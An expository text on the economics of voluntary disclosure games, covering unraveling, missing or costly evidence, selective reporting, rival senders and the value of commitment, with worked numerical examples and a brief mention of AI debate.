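Full disclosure returns if a sender without evidence can prove that she has none. Suppose the garage will certify that it has never inspected a particular car. A seller without a report then shows the certificate, because it gets her 50 instead of the 41 she gets for silence. Every seller who remains silent then has a report, so the earlier proof applies and the price of a car whose seller is silent falls to 0.

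However, this works only if nearly every seller without a report can get such a certificate. Suppose half of all sellers have reports, and nine in ten of the others can prove that they have none. Among sellers who can't produce a certificate, those with a report outnumber those without by ten to one. The formula with *p* = 10/11 gives a threshold of 23, so almost a quarter of the sellers with reports can still hide them.

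A seller gains nothing by saying "I have no report", because a seller with a bad report can say it too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) gives the example of a Senate hearing in the spring of 2007. Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, testified about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors and said 64 times in four hours that he could not recall. He had a reputation for an excellent memory, and even senators from his own party were puzzled, but nobody could show what he remembered.

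They compared games in which the receiver knows whether the sender is informed with games in which only the sender knows. Full disclosure is an equilibrium for a wide range of aims in the first kind, provided the range of possible facts has limits, but it is impossible in the second kind except by coincidence. They also explained why watching the sender investigate may not be enough. If her test sometimes gives no clear result, the receiver may see her run it and still not know whether she learned anything. A public list of every car the garage has inspected would have the same weakness if some inspections ended without a score.

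### Choosing among many pieces of evidence

A sender with many pieces of evidence can show some and hide the rest. Suppose a company shows that its product passed three tests, and a worthless product passes each test half the time. If the company ran only three tests, a worthless product would pass them all with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If it ran ten, a worthless product would pass at least three with probability 1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 94.5 percent.

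Suppose a good product passes each test nine times in ten and a worthless one passes half the time. If the company ran three tests, three passes are 5.8 times as likely for a good product as for a worthless one. If it ran ten but could show only three results, even a worthless product would usually give it three passes to show, and the ratio drops to 1.06. If it ran ten and could have shown them all, the buyer should conclude that the other seven were failures, and that result is about 13,000 times as likely for a worthless product as for a good one. The company shows the same three passes in every case, so the buyer needs to know how many tests it ran and how many results it could show.

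Yudkowsky (2007) gave an informal version of the problem in the LessWrong essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A "clever arguer" is selling a box that may contain a diamond. He points out that it has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty boxes do. The law forbids him to lie but lets him withhold evidence. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can lead a listener who counts only his statements to whatever conclusion he wants, even though each statement is valid evidence. To avoid this, the listener has to consider what the arguer could have said and didn't. By this reasoning, if an arguer with many signs to choose from can offer only one weak one, the listener has a reason to doubt that the box contains a diamond, even though the sign itself is favorable.

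Hyun Song Shin worked out the equilibrium of such a game in 1994, in a model that Xu Jiang explains in his lecture slides. To apply the model to the five car grades, suppose each grade has its own check, which shows whether the car reaches that grade, and the seller receives each result with probability one half. If she knows that her car passed the check for a 3 and failed the check for a 5, it must be a 3 or a 4. She shows the pass, which proves that the car is at least a 3, and hides the failure.

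A buyer who sees only this pass has to ask why the seller isn't showing a better one. A car with a 3 could not have produced one. For a car with a 4, the seller must have missed the result of one check, which has probability ½. For a car with a 5, she must have missed two, which has probability ¼. The buyer therefore weights grades 3, 4 and 5 by 1, ½ and ¼, and pays 3.57. If he thought the seller was showing everything she knew, he would pay 4. If he were sure she had received every result, he would pay 3. When the chance of receiving each result rises to 0.9, the price falls to 3.11. So in this model the buyer is skeptical of what the seller shows him as well as of her silence.

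Shin applied the idea to share prices in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) and presented the model again in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006). A company has several independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. By the time of the report, the manager has learned each project's outcome with probability *θ*. If investors believed her report was complete, they would assume that any project she left out was still in progress. She would then leave out the failures, so complete reporting can't be an equilibrium. In the equilibrium Shin studied, she follows what he called the *sanitization strategy*, reporting all the successes she knows about and none of the failures.

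A project that is missing from the report has either failed, with probability 1 − *r*, or succeeded without the manager knowing it yet, with probability *r*(1 − *θ*). The chance that it is a success is therefore

*q* = (*r* − *θr*)/(1 − *θr*).

Suppose a company has ten projects, each with an even chance of success, and the manager knows the outcome of each with probability 0.8. If she reports three successes, *q* is 1/6 for each of the other seven, and investors should expect about 4.2 successes in total. A naive investor who assumed the other seven were still in progress would expect 6.5. Shin admitted that the strategy is a caricature of how managers report, and that the game also has more complicated equilibria.

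In these models everyone agrees which results are good news, but with a large dataset, whether a result helps the sender may depend on the rest of the data. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studied a sender who can drop any observations she likes and a receiver who doesn't know how many she started with. Suppose 60 percent of patients recover on a good drug and 40 percent on a poor one. A company that tries a poor drug on 1,000 patients will have about 400 recoveries and 600 failures. If it drops 333 of the failures, the remaining data will show 400 recoveries among 667 patients, the same result we would expect from a complete trial of a good drug on 667 patients.

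A regulator who sees these data can't tell the two companies apart, so his belief about the drug falls between good and poor. The company with the good drug suffers from his skepticism even though it has shown him everything. Gao found that, in general, senders with a lot of data and bad news do better than they would under full information, while senders with little data or good news do worse. If the regulator knew that the company had enrolled 1,000 patients, he could treat the missing ones as failures, and Gao shows that the deception would then unravel completely. The less certain he is about the size of the dataset, the more scope a company has to drop observations. In the equilibrium Gao studied, the regulator would do no better by committing in advance to a response to each possible dataset.

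Sometimes the sender can hide evidence only in a certain order. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it accepts outside investors. Outsiders don't know when it started trading. The manager can leave out the early weeks of the record, but she can't pick out the good weeks from the middle. However long a record she shows, there may have been an earlier, worse period, so investors never entirely lose their suspicion.

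In equilibrium, a fund manager sometimes includes early losses in the record she shows, even though the record would look better without them. Some funds have records that look worse than no record at all, whatever the starting date. If all their managers showed nothing, investors would think so badly of a fund without a record that a manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good would rather show everything. Some of these managers therefore show longer records that include early losses, and investors value their funds no less than if they had cut the losses.

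### When the sender prefers a moderate response

A sender who might have no evidence may also have more complicated aims than a car seller. Hummel and colleagues compared the action the sender would like with the one the receiver would choose if he knew the facts. If the two always differ, and the sender's ideal changes less than half as fast as the receiver's as the facts change, there is a single threshold, as in Dye's model, and it doesn't depend on exactly what the sender wants. A receiver choosing between two advisers of this kind who are biased in the same direction should therefore prefer the better informed one, even if she is much more biased.

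The outcome can be quite different if the sender and receiver sometimes agree. Suppose a finance officer advises a council on how much to change its budget. The council wants to make the right change, *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50. There is an even chance that the officer knows *t*. She is more cautious than the council and would prefer a change of about 0.45*t* + 0.19, so the two agree only when *t* is about 0.34.

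In one equilibrium, the officer discloses *t* if it is between −2.58 and 29.54, and the council responds to silence with a change of −2.58. If *t* is 40, her ideal change is 18.2. The council would overshoot this by 21.8 if she disclosed *t* and undershoot it by 20.8 if she didn't, so she stays silent. She also hides values below −2.58, because the council cuts less when she is silent. When she discloses nothing, the council can't tell whether *t* is very high, very low, or unknown to her.

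The same game has a second equilibrium, in which the officer discloses only if *t* is between −0.05 and 4.20. An informed officer discloses about 32 percent of the time in the first equilibrium and about 4 percent in the second. The two equilibria differ only because the officer and the council expect different things of each other.

### How the chance to hide failures encourages risk

So far the sender has had no control over what her evidence is about. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), she first chooses a project. For example, an incumbent politician picks a policy and faces an election before voters have felt its full effects. By then she may have proof of how well the policy is working, which she can publish or withhold. Voters don't see which policy she chose or whether she has proof.

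Suppose one policy is worth 4 for certain, and another is worth 0 or 6 with equal probability. The politician cares only about the voters' estimate of how well her policy has worked, and she gets proof with probability *q*. If voters expect the safe policy, they estimate its value at 4 when she publishes nothing. But she can then do better by switching to the risky one. If it turns out to be worth 6 and she has proof, she publishes it. Otherwise she keeps quiet, and voters still think that the policy is worth 4. On average she gets

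(1 − *q*) · 4 + *q* · (½ · 4 + ½ · 6) = 4 + *q*,

so there is no equilibrium in which she always chooses the safe policy.

If *q* is at most ½, she always chooses the risky policy in equilibrium. Voters know this, and their estimates are right on average, so she gets 3 instead of 4. Secretly switching to the safe policy wouldn't help her. With *q* = 0.2, voters who expect the risky policy value silence at about 2.67. The safe policy would earn her 2.67 the four times in five she had no proof and 4 when she had it, for an average of 2.93, which is less than 3. She would be better off if she could commit in advance to publishing every result.

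The same incentive exists whenever the sender can hide bad outcomes. By staying silent, she can limit how low the receiver's estimate falls, so she benefits from a gamble's best outcomes and is partly protected from its worst. When two projects have the same average value, she never picks the safer one if the difference in risk affects what she can gain by hiding. She will even accept a lower average to get more risk.

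Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that this can cost her up to half of what the best project would bring, but no more. The bound assumes that outcomes are never negative and that she has some chance of getting proof. Let *U* be her average payoff in equilibrium and *x* the observer's estimate after silence. Let *F* be the average value of the worst project she is willing to choose, and *G* that of the best one available. The proof has three steps:

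1. She never gets less than *x*, because she discloses only when that brings her more. So *U* ≥ *x*.
2. Her payoff equals the average value of the projects she chooses, because the observer is right on average. So *U* ≥ *F*.
3. When she has proof, she gets the larger of the outcome and *x*, which can't exceed their sum. The worst project she is willing to choose therefore brings her at most *F* + *x* on average in those cases. The best one would bring her at least *G*. She wouldn't choose the worse project unless it did at least as well, so *F* + *x* ≥ *G*.

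Together these give 2*U* ≥ *G*.

The sender can lose nearly half the average value available to her when good outcomes and proof are both rare. Suppose a risky project pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and she gets proof with probability 0.1. In one equilibrium, she chooses this project, whose average value is 1, over one that pays 1.8 for certain.

The loss is smaller if she also cares about how the project really turns out. If her payoff puts a weight *α* on the true outcome and the rest on the observer's estimate, she gets at least (1 + √*α*)/2 of the best possible payoff. With a weight of one quarter, she gets at least 75 percent.

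An opponent who can get proof gives her a reason to avoid risk, because he will reveal bad outcomes and hide good ones. If only he can get proof, she avoids risk, and her loss has no such limit when she cares only about the observer's estimate. If they are equally likely to get proof, her incentives to take and avoid risk cancel out, and she chooses the best project.

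## When disclosing or finding out costs the sender something

Suppose again that every seller has a report, but now showing it costs money. The garage might charge for a certified copy, or buyers might believe a report only after an independent mechanic has confirmed it. A seller will then disclose only if doing so raises her price by more than the fee.

### The cost threshold

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in an article of 1983, worked out what happens. Let quality again be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, let *c* be the cost of disclosure and let *x* be the buyer's estimate after silence. A seller with quality *t* gets *t* − *c* if she discloses and *x* if she doesn't, so the threshold is *x* + *c*. Silent sellers have qualities between 0 and the threshold, and their average is half of it:

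*x* = (*x* + *c*)/2.

The solution is *x* = *c*, which puts the threshold at 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Share of sellers who are silent | Estimate after silence | Average spending per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

Some sellers in this model are silent only because disclosure is costly. With a cost of 0.1, the silent cars have qualities between 0 and 0.2, and the buyer pays 0.1 for each. Sellers in the lower half of that range benefit from silence because they are paid more than their cars are worth. Those in the upper half would show their reports if it were free, but doing so would raise their price by at most 0.1, which is no more than it costs. The buyer can still be sure that no silent car is better than 0.2, whereas when sellers may have no report, a silent car can be of any quality. Once the cost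 reaches 0.5, the buyer learns nothing from silence.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes Verrecchia's findings that the threshold rises with the cost and falls as the evidence becomes more precise. Suppose the garage's inspection is so rough that the worst result lowers a car's expected quality only to 0.25 and the best raises it only to 0.75, with everything in between equally likely. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.45, and 40 percent of sellers stay silent instead of 20 percent, because a rough report moves the price less and so is less often worth the fee.

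### Why forcing disclosure can waste resources

If every car gets sold anyway, disclosure only moves money from sellers of bad cars to sellers of good ones, as it did with the five grades, so the fees are a loss to sellers as a group. At a cost of 0.25, half of the sellers disclose, and their fees add up to a quarter of the total value of all the cars. Each of them discloses because she would end up with less if she alone kept quiet.

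A duty to disclose would increase the loss. If a report cost 0.5, no seller would choose to buy one, but under the law sellers would have to spend as much on reports as their cars are worth on average. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, even when the information has some social value, and that the best policy would be to subsidize sales without disclosure. In the car example, a subsidy of 0.4 for these sales would raise the effective cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.5, and no seller would disclose. Jovanovic warned that these results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

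The comparison also changes if sellers who stay silent signal their quality in some other wasteful way. A manufacturer might charge a high price and accept lower sales, which a maker of bad products would find less worthwhile. In choosing between this and paying to disclose, she considers her own profit but not what customers lose when she sells less, so a duty to disclose may be worth its cost.

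### Costs that only the sender knows

So far the buyer has known what disclosure costs. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu let the cost vary from sender to sender, and only the sender knows her own. She discloses if her quality less her cost is at least what silence would bring, so the estimate after silence has to satisfy

*x* = E[*t* | *t* − *c* < *x*].

The older models are special cases, which differ only in the costs they assume:

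| Cost of disclosure | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | Full disclosure, as in Grossman and Milgrom |
| The same positive amount for everyone | Jovanovic and Verrecchia |
| 0 for some senders, infinite for the rest | Dye's model, in which some senders have no evidence |
| A fixed share of quality | Akerlof's used-car market |
| So far below 0 that silence is never worthwhile | A duty to disclose |

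Akerlof's used-car market fits the model of costly disclosure because an owner who keeps her car gets a payoff that depends on its quality, as a seller who discloses does. If the car is worth 80 percent as much to her as to a buyer, keeping it is like disclosing at a cost of 20 percent of its value to the buyer.

The two main reasons for silence, having no report and having to pay to show one, can also occur together. If half of sellers have reports and showing one is free, the disclosure threshold is 0.41, as in Dye's model. A fee of 0.1 raises it to 0.52.

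Bertomeu and colleagues proved that full disclosure is possible exactly when the cost never exceeds the sender's quality, with the worst possible quality counted as 0. If everyone else discloses, the receiver can treat silence as 0, so a sender loses by disclosing only if the cost exceeds her quality. A flat fee of 0.1 fails this condition because a seller with a quality of 0.05 would lose money by disclosing. A fee of 20 percent of the car's quality meets it, and full disclosure is then the only equilibrium. If buyers estimated a silent seller's quality at any positive *x*, sellers with qualities below 1.25*x* would stay silent. Their average quality is 0.625*x*, so the estimate would be too high.

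A fee of 60 percent also meets the condition, but now there is a second equilibrium. If the buyer assumes an undisclosed car is worth 0, every seller discloses and keeps 40 percent of her car's value, or 0.2 on average. If he assumes it is worth 0.5 on average and pays that, nobody discloses, because even the seller of a perfect car would keep only 0.4. Both beliefs are correct given what sellers do. A skeptical buyer can still force full disclosure, but sellers then pay 60 percent of what their cars are worth in fees.

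Bertomeu and colleagues chose between such equilibria using a test that Joseph Farrell had proposed for cheap talk. Suppose sellers expect full disclosure, and one says, "I am silent because reports cost too much, so treat me as an average seller." If the buyer believed this, every seller would gain by saying it, so the buyer would be right to treat the silent seller as average. Full disclosure therefore fails the test. In general, only the equilibrium with the highest price after silence can pass, and full disclosure can pass only if there is no other equilibrium. The test assumes that the buyer will listen to such a claim, but a determined skeptic might refuse.

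Even a flat cost can allow several equilibria if senders fall into distinct groups. In one example, a third of companies have values around 2.7, the rest have values around 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. In one equilibrium, investors value silent companies at about 2.9, so companies worth more than 5.9 disclose, including nearly all of the better group. In another, investors value silent companies at about 5.8, so only companies worth more than 8.8 disclose and nearly all of the better group stays silent. In a third, investors value silent companies at about 3.7, and raising the cost slightly would lead to more disclosure. Farrell's test rules out the equilibria at 2.9 and 3.7.

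A flat disclosure cost doesn't always lead to silence. Disclosure stops when the best silent sender's quality exceeds the average silent sender's by less than the cost. If quality lies between 0 and 1, this gap shrinks toward 0 as the disclosure threshold falls. But if quality has no lower limit and very low quality is common enough, the gap may never fall below some minimum. In an example from Bertomeu and colleagues, the gap is always at least 1, so everyone discloses at any cost below 1.

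Bertomeu and colleagues also described an odd way to restore full disclosure when proof is too expensive. Suppose a certified report costs 0.1 and a seller's car is worth 0.04. She could publicly spend 0.04 on something that proves nothing. If buyers infer from this that her car is worth 0.04, she breaks even, and no other seller gains by copying her. A seller without a report could do the same, but would have to spend 0.5, the value of an average car. Bertomeu and colleagues doubted that managers would settle on an equilibrium that leaves so many of them with nothing.

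They fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that did or didn't publish an earnings forecast. Many published forecasts were bad news. Neither a flat cost nor missing evidence can explain this, since both predict that managers will hide every result below some level. In the fitted model, the average cost of disclosure is 1.8 times the typical size of an earnings surprise, but it varies so much that about a third of companies would have a negative cost and gain from publishing bad news. This "cost" is inferred from managers' choices and covers anything that makes them more or less willing to disclose. The estimate also assumes that this cost is unrelated to the company's earnings. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with a range of different costs.

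### When the receiver will get other news

A small cost can matter much more if the receiver is about to learn something from another source. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) considers a bank whose investors withdraw their money unless they expect its assets to be worth at least a certain amount. The bank can pay to prove what its assets are worth. Afterward, a regulator publishes a stress test, which measures the same thing less precisely.

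Without the stress test, every sound bank pays for disclosure, and investors correctly conclude that silent banks are unsound. Now suppose there is a test, and disclosure costs a tenth of what a bank would lose if investors withdrew. A bank with a 95 percent chance of a reassuring result does better to stay silent. When the best banks are silent, silence becomes a less bad sign, so slightly weaker banks stop disclosing too. That makes silence look better still, and even more banks stop disclosing. Quigley and Walther called this process *reverse unraveling*. They showed that a small improvement in the stress test can greatly reduce what banks disclose, and may leave investors knowing less overall.

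The argument holds only if banks decide whether to publish their accounts before they see the test result. A bank that could wait for a bad result and still publish in time to prevent withdrawals would have more reason to disclose. Quigley and Walther thought that publishing after the result would often be too late in a financial crisis. They also argued that strong banks' silence may be useful in a crisis because it protects weak banks from withdrawals.

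### When the receiver sets the terms

Disclosure can also hurt the sender because of what people do with the evidence. A company that publishes its profit margins informs its competitors as well as its investors, and a country that proves its military strength may show an enemy how to defeat it. Sometimes the receiver himself uses the evidence against the sender.

For example, suppose the sender is a customer who can prove how much she would pay for a product, and the receiver is a monopolist who can make it at no cost. If she proves that she would pay 0.8, he charges her 0.8, and she gains nothing from the purchase. In the earlier proof, the best silent type disclosed her evidence because it would get her a better deal. Here no customer can do better by proving her exact value than by saying nothing, so the proof fails.

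Suppose each customer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If all customers stay silent, the monopolist charges 0.5 and half of them buy. His average profit is 0.25 per customer, and customers gain 0.125 on average. No customer gains by proving her value, since someone who would pay only 0.4 would be charged 0.4. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. The worst type to be mistaken for is the customer with the highest value, and if the monopolist charges silent customers 1, they lose nothing by proving what they would pay. He then earns an average of 0.5 per customer, and customers gain nothing.

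Customers can do better than in either case by making vague statements. Suppose customers with values above ½ prove only that their values are above ½, those with values between ¼ and ½ prove only that their values are in that range, and so on down. The monopolist's best price for each group is the bottom of its range, so everyone buys. His profit is 1/3, and customers gain 1/6 on average. If a customer makes any other statement, he charges her the highest value consistent with it, so she gains nothing by making one.

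Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) generalize this example in *From Design to Disclosure*. They show that for any policy for revealing information that the sender could have committed to before learning her type, some equilibrium of the ordinary disclosure game, in which she makes no commitment, gives her and the receiver the same average payoffs or payoffs arbitrarily close to them. With the monopolist, any division is therefore possible in which he gets at least 0.25, customers get at least 0, and the total is no more than 0.5.

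The result needs three conditions. First, the sender must never do better by proving her exact type than by leaving the receiver with any other belief. Second, each message must have a worst-case type. Third, types must vary continuously, and small changes in the receiver's beliefs or actions must not cause certain kinds of sudden changes in his payoff. Titova and Zhang found that a sender may not need commitment when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Ali and colleagues give nearly the opposite reason, that the receiver can adjust his offer so finely that he takes everything a sender who disclosed everything would have gained.

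They applied the result to insurance. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests, partly out of concern that customers who were allowed to show their results would in effect have to. If a single insurer sets the terms, a customer who proves her exact risk gets a contract barely better than no insurance. But in some equilibria, customers reveal just enough to get better terms than they would under a ban. The theory doesn't settle whether a ban helps customers, because that depends on which equilibrium they and the insurer end up in.

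### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

A seller may also be able to choose whether to obtain evidence. Suppose no car has a report yet. A seller can have her car inspected for 0.1 and show the result for free, and buyers can't tell whether she has done so. If nobody had an inspection, buyers would pay 0.5 for every car. But a seller could then have her car inspected in secret, show a result above 0.5 and hide anything lower. That would raise her price by 0.125 on average, which is more than the fee. In the only equilibrium, every seller pays for an inspection, and buyers value a car at 0 if its seller shows no result. Sellers get 0.5 on average, or 0.4 after the fee.

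Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish any inspection result. A seller can no longer hide a bad one, so if she has her car inspected, she gets 0.5 on average, minus the fee. If she skips the inspection, buyers can infer from her silence that she has no result, so she gets 0.5 and pays no fee. No seller therefore has her car inspected, and buyers learn nothing.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that sellers test their products and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but don't test when the law requires them to disclose. The law removes the advantage of testing, which was the chance to hide a bad result. It also removes buyers' suspicion that a silent seller is hiding one, which had given sellers a reason to test. Both effects depend on enforcement, because if a seller could test and hide the result, buyers would have no reason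 to trust her silence.

If inspection is more expensive, the outcome without such a law depends on what buyers believe. At a fee of 0.3, a secret inspection is no longer worth the fee if buyers offer 0.5 for a car whose seller discloses nothing, so an equilibrium without inspections is possible. But if buyers assume such a car is worth 0, every seller will pay for an inspection. Skepticism can thus make sellers produce evidence as well as disclose it, even when the evidence costs more than half an average car's value.

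### Learning in secret

A seller may also choose which test to run. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), Escudé studied a sender who can secretly run any test, at no cost, on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a car is sound or faulty. If she can prove something that leaves her better off than when she started, even when the receiver interprets her proof as skeptically as possible, then in every equilibrium he learns exactly what she learned.

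This holds even if the sender's evidence is imprecise. Suppose a car is sound with probability 0.4, and the best certificate proves only that tests have raised this probability to at least 0.6. If buyers took the certificate to mean 0.8, the seller could switch to a less demanding test that raises the probability to exactly 0.6. She would then qualify for the certificate two thirds of the time instead of half, and buyers couldn't see the difference. So buyers should take the certificate to mean 0.6, and the seller has no reason to learn more than it can show.

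However, the receiver may still learn very little, because the sender can choose to remain ignorant. The dealer in the earlier example sold 80 of her 100 cars by publicly committing to a test that the 40 sound cars and 40 of the 60 faulty ones passed. A seller whose car has the same odds of being sound can do just as well by running such a test in secret, because a pass is enough to make the sale and she has no reason to learn more. She then tells the buyer everything she knows, but a car that passes is still as likely to be faulty as sound.

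For this to work, the seller has to be able to prove what all her tests together imply. An ordinary certificate doesn't prove that, because she could have taken a car that failed at one garage to others until it passed.

Escudé also found that the buyer does best if the seller can prove only that the car is certainly sound, and the buyer can't verify any less conclusive claim. A partial pass is then worthless to the seller, so she runs a perfect test and shows the result whenever it is good. If she can prove nothing better than what the buyer already believed, then in one equilibrium she learns nothing and tells him nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for her.

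Tests that cost money give sellers another reason to learn only a little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies a seller who doesn't yet know an asset's quality and chooses both a costly test and which results to disclose. It finds that sellers choose tests and disclosure policies that make the value of an undisclosed asset as low as possible, so simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. In the paper's model, a regulator could make the market better informed and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

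## Rival senders, fixed response rules and conditional disclosure

A report that the seller hides can still reach the buyer if somebody else has a copy and wants the price to fall. For example, a rival dealer might have the garage's report on the seller's car and hope to win the customer by making the car look bad. The buyer is naive, so he keeps his estimate of 50 if nobody shows him anything. The seller shows the report if the car scores 80, and the rival shows it if the car scores 20. Either way, the buyer learns the score without inferring anything from silence. Without the rival, he would overpay for every car scoring below 50, by 25 on average.

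### When competition protects a naive receiver

The buyer learns the score whatever his starting estimate. The seller discloses any score above it and the rival discloses any score below it, so both stay silent only if the estimate is already right. This works even if the buyer doesn't know which of them wants the higher price, as long as their interests are opposed and both can prove the score. Skepticism couldn't help him when he faced a single sender who might want either a high or a low estimate.

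Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties, commonly believed to bring out all the relevant evidence, may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. Such a receiver can rely on skepticism instead. If he lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition doesn't generally make up for it, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, relies on the same idea.

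Milgrom and Roberts identified another favorable case, in which the receiver wants what is best for the parties themselves. Suppose a council wants to build a clinic where it will bring two villages the greatest total benefit, and the northern site looks better at first. Both villages have a survey showing that the northern site would be worth 3 to each of them, while the southern site would be worth 8 to one and 1 to the other, for a total of 9 rather than 6. The village that would get 8 from the southern site will publish the survey. Whenever the right choice has a higher total than the one the council would make without the evidence, at least one party must gain from the right choice and so has a reason to disclose the evidence.

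Competition fails to force disclosure when the senders all want to hide the same thing. Two car dealers will expose faults in each other's cars, but neither wants buyers to hear about a defect that lowers the value of every used car. Adding more dealers wouldn't help, because they would want to hide it too. A skeptical buyer could still force the evidence out by asking each dealer to prove that her cars don't have the defect, but only if he had heard of the defect.

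A rival also doesn't help the buyer if he can't prove what he knows. He can say that the seller is hiding a bad report, but he has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true, so the buyer has no reason to believe him. If the seller always has the report and the rival has a copy to show half the time, a naive buyer overpays for half of the bad cars instead of all of them.

When neither sender is sure to have evidence, opposed interests can even be a disadvantage to a careful receiver. Let quality run from 0 to 1 again, and let each sender have evidence with probability one half, independently of the other. The average squared errors are:

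| Senders | Naive receiver, who estimates 0.5 after silence | Receiver who draws the right inference |
|---|---|---|
| One, who wants a high estimate | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Two, who both want a high estimate | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Two with opposed aims | 0.042 | 0.042 |

A naive receiver does best when the senders are opponents, while a careful receiver does best when they are allies. If two senders both want a high estimate, at least one of them has evidence three times in four, and either will show any quality above a third. If they are opponents, the seller hides bad news that the rival doesn't have, and the rival hides good news that the seller doesn't have. Silence is then equally likely at every quality, so the careful receiver can infer nothing from it.

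### Announcing a response in advance

In a wide class of disclosure games, a receiver, such as a car buyer, does no better by committing in advance to how he will respond to anything the sender might show him. Commitment can help the sender, since a dealer who commits to a test can sell more cars than one who doesn't.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe an employer who judges an applicant by her performance in two earlier jobs but has time to interview only one of her former bosses. Suppose her performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and he wants to hire her if the two add up to at least 1. If he hires anyone who can show a performance above ½ in either job, he makes a mistake a quarter of the time. Under the best rule, which requires ⅔, he makes a mistake a sixth of the time.

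An employer who had announced nothing could reach the same rule by thinking about what the applicant left out. If she directs him to the better of her two jobs, and her performance there was *v*, her performance in the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *v*. The two add up to at least 1 with probability

[*v* − (1 − *v*)] / *v* = 2 − 1/*v*,

which is at least ½ exactly when *v* is at least ⅔. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule in their model is always credible in this sense: the speaker has a best strategy that makes following the rule the listener's best response.

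Sometimes the best rule involves a random check. In their example, a lawyer argues that her client should go free because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness has named one of ten hours, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. If the judge can't use chance, his best rule gets 9 of the 100 combinations wrong. If he can, he asks the lawyer to state both hours, tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate, and releases the client if the lawyer was right about that witness. In the ten combinations where the witnesses agree, she has to misstate one of the hours to claim a contradiction, and he catches her half the time. He therefore gets an average of 5 of the 100 combinations wrong.

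In Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, the speaker chooses which evidence to present, and random responses no longer help. For example, there may be five facts, each as likely to support her as not. The listener should agree with her if at least three do, but she has time to present only two. If he accepts any two supporting facts, he is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. He does better if he divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts has such a pair, so he is wrong in only 4 cases. He has good reason to follow this rule, even though it may look arbitrary. A speaker who presents one fact from each group must have no pair from the same group, so he is right to refuse her because she has only two supporting facts.

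### Why the receiver gains nothing by committing

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) proved a similar result for receivers who respond with a number, such as a price or a salary. The sender has evidence and can show all or only part of it. She always wants a higher number, while the receiver wants to choose a number as close as possible to the right one.

Their main example is a professor negotiating her salary with a dean. Half of professors have no evidence of their market value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get 50, their average value.

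To do better, the dean would have to pay professors with bad evidence a different salary from those with none. If he pays less for bad evidence, professors will hide it. If he pays more, they will show it, but he will be paying more to people who are worth less. He could always reduce his error by moving the two salaries closer together, so the best policy he could announce is the one he would have followed anyway. Someone with more evidence can imitate someone with less, but not the other way round, so the receiver can separate them only when the person with more evidence deserves more.

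The theorem also needs an assumption that Hart and colleagues call *truth-leaning*. A sender shows all her evidence if hiding some would serve her equally well, and every sender has a tiny chance of showing all of it regardless. This rules out some strange equilibria. Suppose a few professors have both good and bad evidence and are worth only 42. The dean might then ignore good evidence because he assumes that anyone who shows it is probably also hiding bad evidence. If nobody shows any, nothing proves him wrong. With truth-leaning, the dean attributes unexpected good evidence to someone who has nothing else to show.

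We can check the result on the game from earlier in which the sender has evidence with probability *p* and quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the receiver announces that he will estimate a silent sender's quality at *x*. Senders with evidence then disclose if their quality is above *x*, and his average squared error is

(1 − *p*) · [1/12 + (½ − *x*)²] + *p* · *x*³/3.

The first term comes from senders without evidence, and the second from senders who hide their evidence. Setting the derivative to 0 gives the same equation that determined the disclosure threshold without commitment. For *p* = 0.5, the best value to announce is therefore 0.41, the same as the equilibrium estimate.

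| Announced estimate after silence | Share of senders with evidence who disclose | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.088 |
| 0.41 | 59% | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.063 |

The two values agree because a small change in *x* affects the disclosure decisions only of senders whose quality is almost exactly *x*. The receiver estimates their quality at about *x* whether they disclose or not, so he gains nothing by changing their decisions. The best *x* is therefore the one that best fits the senders who are already silent, which is their average quality.

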